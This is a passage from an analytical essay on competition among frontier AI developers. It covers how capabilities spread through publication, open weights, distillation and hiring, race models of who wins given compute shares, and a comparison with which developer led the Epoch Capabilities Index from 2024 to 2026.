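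It also predicts a lag that keeps growing, but the measured lag has risen and fallen. Followers who copy nearly everything after a delay would fit that pattern better. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes a similar situation. As methods and chips improve, a given capability gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the *access effect*). For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the same improvements also let the largest spenders do more with their budgets (the *performance effect*), so they keep reaching new capabilities first and others follow.

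The size of the lag roughly agrees with this. If every developer used the same methods and effective compute grew 14-fold a year, as in the meek-models argument, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute would be 10.5 months behind. But Pilz and colleagues' model includes no element of chance, so the largest spender wins every race in it, however quickly the others follow.

### How discoveries spread

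Published papers help everyone who reads them, including the largest developers, but companies now publish less about their most valuable methods. Google DeepMind eventually published the details of AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, but OpenAI has never published a full account of how it trained o1.

Knowing that something is possible can be enough to start a rival on the right path. Before the AlphaFold 2 paper came out, a small academic team knew only the outline of the design. Within seven months of the program's release, the team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80 percent on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90. A developer can't stop rivals from learning this way once it has made a result public, but it can delay them by using the new model only internally.

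Open weights give rivals a finished model to build on. People quoted in AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* say that in China, DeepSeek releases a strong base model and other developers close the remaining gap with further training. It is unclear whether strong open models are becoming less available. Alibaba keeps its best models closed and Meta has moved in the same direction, but Baidu switched to open weights after DeepSeek's success, and Amazon released the weights of Ergo in December 2026.

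Training on a rival's outputs, often loosely called *distillation*, probably helps small developers the most. A developer asks a stronger model questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. The House committee finds that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

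Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs by a factor of several. That would more than make up for the twofold disadvantage in our example, but not for a tenfold one. But the saving lasts only until the copy is about as good as the original, so distillation helps a developer catch up with the leader but not overtake it.

This channel is narrowing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and lists a crackdown on distillation among the causes. If developers kept their best models internal, the channel would close completely until those models were released. Some of what closed developers learn may never leak. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) predicts that closed developers will pull ahead in at least one area, perhaps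 by training directly on feedback from their users.

Staff who change jobs carry knowledge between larger and smaller developers. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but the largest developers also hire from smaller ones and pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Hiring may therefore help larger developers more than smaller ones.

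Epoch AI concludes that all these channels together probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute. For developers closer in size, the speed of copying matters. In the race to three breakthroughs, the larger developer wins 79 percent of the time if neither side can copy and 67 percent if copying is immediate. It wins 72 percent of the time if copying takes a random time averaging four months, and 74 percent if the average is seven months. So lags like those in the table remove about half of the extra advantage the larger developer gets from accumulation, but they don't bring its win rate below its compute share.

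### When developers choose to publish

The win rate can fall further if developers also publish the last step. In Gan's model of ideal open source, described earlier, all N labs finish on the same date, and each has a 1/N chance of winning the commercial prize.

Gan gives every lab the same compute, but the result doesn't depend on that assumption. A developer with twice its rival's compute would arrive on the same date as its rival and win half the time. When rivals can copy only finished breakthroughs, it still wins 2/3 of the time.

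Publication also removes the reason to hurry. A lab that speeds up brings every lab's finish forward equally, so it gains no lead over its rivals, and it adds to a risk of catastrophe that it now takes fully into account. In Gan's baseline, three labs that keep their findings private put 50 percent of their compute into research and finish in 18 months. With full publication, they put in an average of 0.06 percent and finish in 69 months.

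*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models the decision to publish by assuming that each developer tries to maximise its lead over its best rival, or to minimise its deficit. A developer that opens its model benefits from outside contributors and a better reputation, but its rivals benefit too. It opens the model if its own gain is larger than the resulting improvement in its best rival's position.

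Suppose the larger developer has made 10 units of progress and the smaller one 7. If the smaller developer publishes its model, it gains 1 unit and its rival gains only 0.3, because the rival has little to learn from it. This shrinks the gap from 3 units to 2.3, so the smaller developer publishes. If the larger developer published, it would gain 1 unit but its rival would gain 2, cutting its lead to 2 units, so it keeps its model closed.

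A third developer can change the leader's decision because only the leader's advantage over its closest rival counts. Suppose the third developer stands at 9.5 and would gain only 0.5 from the leader's model. Publishing would then increase the leader's advantage over its closest rival from 0.5 to 1, so the leader would publish even though the developer at 7 would gain 2. With many developers, such effects can make stable outcomes very hard to compute. Mladenovic and colleagues prove that deciding whether a stable outcome exists in which anyone publishes is, in general, NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

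The prediction that followers publish more than leaders fits recent behaviour fairly well. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it released GPT-5, a closed model that scored 9 points higher on the ECI. Amazon published Ergo's weights when Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier. But developers may have motives that the theoretical model leaves out. The House Homeland Security Committee describes open-weight releases as a deliberate, state-backed Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent.

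In the model, a follower also benefits from narrowing the gap, even if it still loses. In a true winner-take-all race without luck, losing by less would bring no benefit.

Spillovers can help the larger developer if followers publish and leaders don't. If the larger developer can use half of the smaller one's progress, and the smaller one can use none of the larger one's, their effective speeds are 2.5 and 1, and the larger one wins 71 percent of memoryless races. If progress spills over only in the other direction, at the same rate, both have an effective speed of 2 and each wins half the time. A model with a single value of φ for both directions can't represent this difference.

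### How to measure φ

Estimates from other industries are of limited use. Epoch AI cites a finding that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3 percent. But market value is a poor measure of research speed, and it also reflects how much of the market the other firms take.

Developers could record where each improvement in their models came from. In the two-developer example with φ at 0.5, half of the smaller developer's progress would come from its rival, and a fifth of the larger one's would. Separate records for each developer would also show whether spillovers run mostly in one direction. But researchers may not know, or may not admit, where an idea came from.

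A sudden loss of access to a rival's outputs would be better evidence. If a follower had kept a steady lag, but began falling another month behind every five months after the rival blocked it from collecting outputs, about a fifth of its progress must have come from those outputs. The current crackdown on distillation could provide such a test, but export controls are also limiting the same developers' compute, so the two effects would be hard to separate.

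Experiments with AI agents would avoid this problem. One team of agents could work on a research task alone, and an identical team could work on it while reading the results of a third team with twice the compute. If search speed is proportional to compute and reading the results cuts the time from 30 days to 15, then 1 + 2φ = 2 and φ is 0.5. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with the third team sharing only its finished breakthroughs, not its experiment logs. If φ fell sharply, a developer could protect most of its lead by keeping its unfinished work secret.

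## How compute shares compare with who has led

By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI used slightly more compute than any other developer at the end of 2025. The proportional rule gives it a 28 percent chance of winning, but it had the highest-scoring model for about three quarters of the time between January 2024 and September 2026. OpenAI's lead in compute is too small to explain most of that success, so its record is weaker evidence than it seems that the largest developer wins more often than its share of compute would predict.

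### Predicted win rates for five developers

With five developers, developer i wins with probability c_i^r / Σc_j^r, where r is the decisiveness exponent. At r = 2, with compute in millions of H100-equivalents, OpenAI's chance is

1.743² / (1.743² + 1.583² + 1.190² + 0.996² + 0.615²) = 3.04 / 8.33 = 36%.

The table shows results for three values of r. Memoryless search with a research elasticity of 0.5 would give r = 0.5, and an accumulation exponent of 2 without diminishing returns would give r = 2.

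| Developer | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 24% | 28% | 36% |
| Google DeepMind | 23% | 26% | 30% |
| Anthropic | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 18% | 16% | 12% |
| SpaceXAI | 14% | 10% | 5% |

Anthropic's chance hardly depends on r, because its compute is close to the average of the five developers. It depends more on how much compute Anthropic really had. With the other four at their medians and r = 1, Anthropic's chance is 15 percent if its compute is at the bottom of its 90 percent interval and 26 percent if it is at the top.

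A higher r magnifies such errors. If r = 2 and OpenAI is at the bottom of its interval while DeepMind is at the top of its own, OpenAI wins 14 percent of the time and DeepMind 60 percent. With the extremes reversed, OpenAI wins 56 percent of the time and DeepMind 12 percent.

The totals may also leave out chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI guesses that including these chips would add roughly 25 percent to each developer's compute. At r = 1, that would raise OpenAI's chance of winning to 32 percent and Anthropic's to 22 percent.

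### Who has had the top score

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides the most consistent record of leaders. Epoch AI scales it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table lists each period in which one developer had the highest score. Every row but the last uses Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026.

| Lead began | Developer | Record-setting models | Days in the lead |
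|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 59 (from 1 January 2024) |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 72 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 200 |
| 31 March 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
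| 18 November 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 180 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 86 |
| About 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Later shared |

Up to 3 September 2026, OpenAI led on 74 percent of days, Anthropic on 22 percent and DeepMind on 4 percent. Meta and SpaceXAI never led, and neither did any Chinese developer.

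The last date is when Artificial Analysis published *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives the model an ECI score of 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Mantell and Stewart reported in the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 had caught up with GPT-6 Astra. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) names those newer models, one from each company, as the top two in November.

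Some of these leads are too small to mean much. Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, but the 90 percent interval for each model is about six points wide. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as it adds models and tests. In another version of its data, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points, which could raise OpenAI's share of days in the lead to as much as 83 percent.

Anthropic does better on another measure, METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI agent can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to the news site Aigazine, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of more than four hours when OpenAI's latest models were at two to three hours. Aigazine reports that its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 14.5 hours in early 2026, METR's highest estimate up to then. OpenAI had the top ECI score at that time.

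METR's figures can't provide a full second record of who has led. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and it has no figures for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in 2026, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

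Other tests also disagree about the leader. In September, Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5.1 five points above GPT-6 Astra on its index, the reverse of the ECI's order. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of work in fields such as chip design and finance. So by late 2026 the leader was either OpenAI or Anthropic, depending on the test.

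### Scoring the predictions

The outcome of a single race can't show that a prediction of 28 percent was wrong, but we can compare forecasting methods over many races. For each method, we multiply the probabilities it gave to the outcomes that occurred. The method with the larger product fits the record better.

To get a list of separate results, we can take the ECI leader on the first day of each quarter from January 2024 to July 2026. OpenAI led on seven of these eleven days, Anthropic on three and DeepMind on one. The product for the proportional rule is therefore 0.284⁷ × 0.194³ × 0.258. Any prediction about eleven races would give a tiny product, so only comparisons matter. The proportional rule's product is about 14 times as large as that of a forecast that gives all five developers an equal chance. The ratio is about 4 for r = 0.5 and about 62 for r = 2.

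Compute shares were therefore more useful than no information, and r = 2 fits about 4.4 times as well as r = 1. But the eleven results aren't independent, because a developer that leads in July often still leads in October with the same model or a closely related one. That ratio would be moderate evidence for r = 2 if they were independent, but if they contain only as much information as four independent races, r = 2 fits just 1.7 times as well. Even if r were 2, it would typically take about 74 independent races for r = 2 to fit 20 times as well as r = 1.

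Raising r also can't explain why OpenAI has led so much more often than DeepMind. OpenAI had only 1.10 times as much compute, by the medians, but it led for almost 19 times as many days. r would have to be about 30 to turn a compute ratio of 1.10 into odds of 19 to 1. Anthropic would then almost never lead, but it led more than a fifth of the time.

Errors in the compute estimates could explain part of this. If OpenAI's compute were at the top of its interval and DeepMind's at the bottom, an r of 3.8 would be enough. OpenAI may also have used its compute better, or DeepMind may have put less of its compute into the kind of model that the ECI measures. OpenAI would have led on the same days without its more expensive Pro models, so they are not the reason.

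### Meta and SpaceXAI

Together, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI had 26 percent of the five developers' compute. If the eleven quarterly results were independent, the chance of neither ever leading would be 3 or 4 percent at r = 1 and 14 percent at r = 2. With only four independent races, the chance at r = 1 would be 30 percent. Neither has led, which is a large part of why r = 2 fits better, but this isn't very surprising under either value.

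Meta's compute at the end of 2025 is a poor guide to what it had earlier. Its best model at that time, Llama 4 Maverick, was released in April and scored 133. That was 22 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro, or about 19 months at the recent pace of 14 points a year. But according to Epoch AI, Meta turned sharply towards frontier AI only in late 2025, when it also began renting chips from other companies. Before then, about half of its chips went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements, according to outside estimates.

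Meta then narrowed the gap quickly. Its Muse Spark 1.2 scored 155.2 in August 2026, which put Meta about six months behind the leader. This makes Meta a weaker counterexample to the proportional rule than it seemed at the end of 2025, because much of its compute was then too new to have produced a model.

SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five, so it should seldom lead if compute share equals the chance of leading. It came close in July 2025, when Grok 4 scored 146.9 against 147.5 for OpenAI's o3-pro. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later, and it scored three points higher. Epoch AI's speculative estimates suggest that SpaceXAI trained Grok 4 with 5 × 10^26 operations, more than seven times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-5. If so, SpaceXAI put more compute into one training run than a larger rival did and still had the weaker model.

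In 2026 SpaceXAI's parent company agreed to rent its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, to Anthropic. Counting that site's chips as Anthropic's in the end-2025 figures raises Anthropic's chance of winning at r = 1 from 19 to 24 percent and cuts SpaceXAI's from 10 to 5 percent. At r = 2, SpaceXAI's chance falls to about 1 percent.

SpaceXAI may still be competing despite the deal. Epoch AI reports that the company plans to expand its second site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what it used in total at the end of 2025. But Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of the second site, more than its whole compute bill for 2025. SpaceX evidently valued the chips more for rent than for improving Grok.

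SpaceXAI was still behind in August 2026. Its Grok 4.6 scored 6.3 points lower than Claude Fable 5 in Epoch AI's data, a gap equal to about five months of progress at the recent pace.

### Whether leads last

If progress accumulates, a developer that is ahead should be more likely to set the next record than its compute alone would suggest, whereas in memoryless search being ahead should make no difference. The 17 ECI records from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5 allow a rough test.

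OpenAI set 12 of these records, far more than its compute share implies, but it did no better when it was already ahead. It set the next record 8 out of 13 times when it held the current one, and all 4 times when Anthropic or DeepMind did. So the advantage seems specific to OpenAI rather than a result of being ahead.

Release schedules make this test less reliable. A developer may release its best model weeks before a rival finishes its own, so the lead can change even if one developer's research is always ahead. Comparing each developer's best score at longer intervals reduces this problem.

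| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 142.7 | 155.1 | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 135.2 | 153.1 | 157.1 |
| Anthropic | 134.3 | 150.0 | 162.5 |
| SpaceXAI | 130.8 | 146.9 | 156.2 |
| Meta | 129.0 | 133.0 | 155.2 |

The developers ranked in the same order at the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. If the 2025 order had come from a new memoryless race, in which each place goes to one of the remaining developers with probability proportional to its compute, the chance of repeating the 2024 order would have been 1.7 percent. The chance rises to about 3 percent if we ignore the order of DeepMind and Anthropic, whose 2024 scores were less than a point apart.

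This is evidence against a fresh start each year. Accumulation would explain it, but so would differences in researchers or management that last for years. Large gaps also closed quickly in 2026, when Anthropic went from third to first and Meta made up about a year of its lag in under eight months. That is hard to reconcile with a very high accumulation exponent, unless followers can also copy much of the leaders' work.

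The time between successive records is another clue to whether progress accumulates. It varies by about 100 percent of its average in memoryless search and by less when progress accumulates. From Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro, the 16 waits for the next record averaged 52 days and varied by 48 percent, close to the 52 percent for a Weibull race with k = 2.

The result depends heavily on whether we include GPT-4's lead, which lasted 352 days from March 2023, more than three times as long as any model's since. With GPT-4 included, the variation is 110 percent, about what memoryless search predicts. The figure may also reflect how often companies release products more than how research works, because a company that releases a model every few months will set records at fairly regular intervals however it makes its discoveries.

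### Anthropic and the effect of success on compute

Anthropic has often been near the front with less compute than OpenAI, which is consistent with the proportional rule because a developer without the most compute would still lead some of the time. Under the rule, Anthropic has a 19 percent chance among the five, and Anthropic set 3 of the 17 records, or 18 percent.

Compute shares and time in the lead match less closely in individual years. OpenAI's compute grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later. Anthropic spent just over 40 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025. If compute was proportional to spending, and time in the lead was proportional to compute, Anthropic would have led on about 29 percent of the days when one of the two was ahead. It led on 34 percent of those days in 2024 and none in 2025.

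Anthropic has since narrowed the gap in compute. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, against $433 million for the whole of 2023. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, or $12.5 billion in an average quarter. On those figures, Anthropic accounts for about 44 percent of the pair's spending. Under the proportional rule, Anthropic should now lead nearly as often as OpenAI, which roughly fits the tests from autumn 2026.

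But good models may have caused the rise in compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when demand for AI coding tools was rising fast. In April it expanded its agreements with Amazon and Google and began renting compute from CoreWeave, and in May it made the Colossus deal. Epoch AI expects revenue and the funding it attracts to give Anthropic and OpenAI a growing share of the world's compute.

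Developers with successful models earn more, attract more investment and buy more chips. This reverse causation would link compute to leading even if compute did nothing for research. The problem is serious for the scores above, which use compute from the end of 2025 to explain leads that mostly came earlier. OpenAI's time in the lead during 2024 and 2025 may be one reason it had the most compute by the end of 2025. If so, the scores overstate how well compute predicts the leader, and may overstate r as well.

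Using only leads that came after the compute estimates avoids most of this problem. Between 1 January and 3 September 2026, OpenAI led for 65 percent of the days and Anthropic for 35 percent. When only those two developers are compared, the end-2025 medians give OpenAI 59 percent and Anthropic 41 percent at r = 1, and 68 and 32 percent at r = 2. The actual split falls between these predictions, but the lead changed only once before GPT-6 Astra, and it didn't change at all before then in the version of the ECI that has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead of Fable 5.

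Anthropic's share is higher if we count only R&D compute. If Anthropic had 80 percent as much R&D compute as OpenAI, as in the earlier illustration, the proportional rule would give it 44 percent of the pair's leads instead of 41 percent.

Counting unreleased models could change the record of who led. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview by May 2026, but Epoch AI's data list that version without an ECI score. If it was better than GPT-5.5 Pro, Anthropic took the lead weeks earlier than the table shows. OpenAI and DeepMind may also have had better models that they hadn't released, so a record of released models partly reflects how soon each company chooses to release them.
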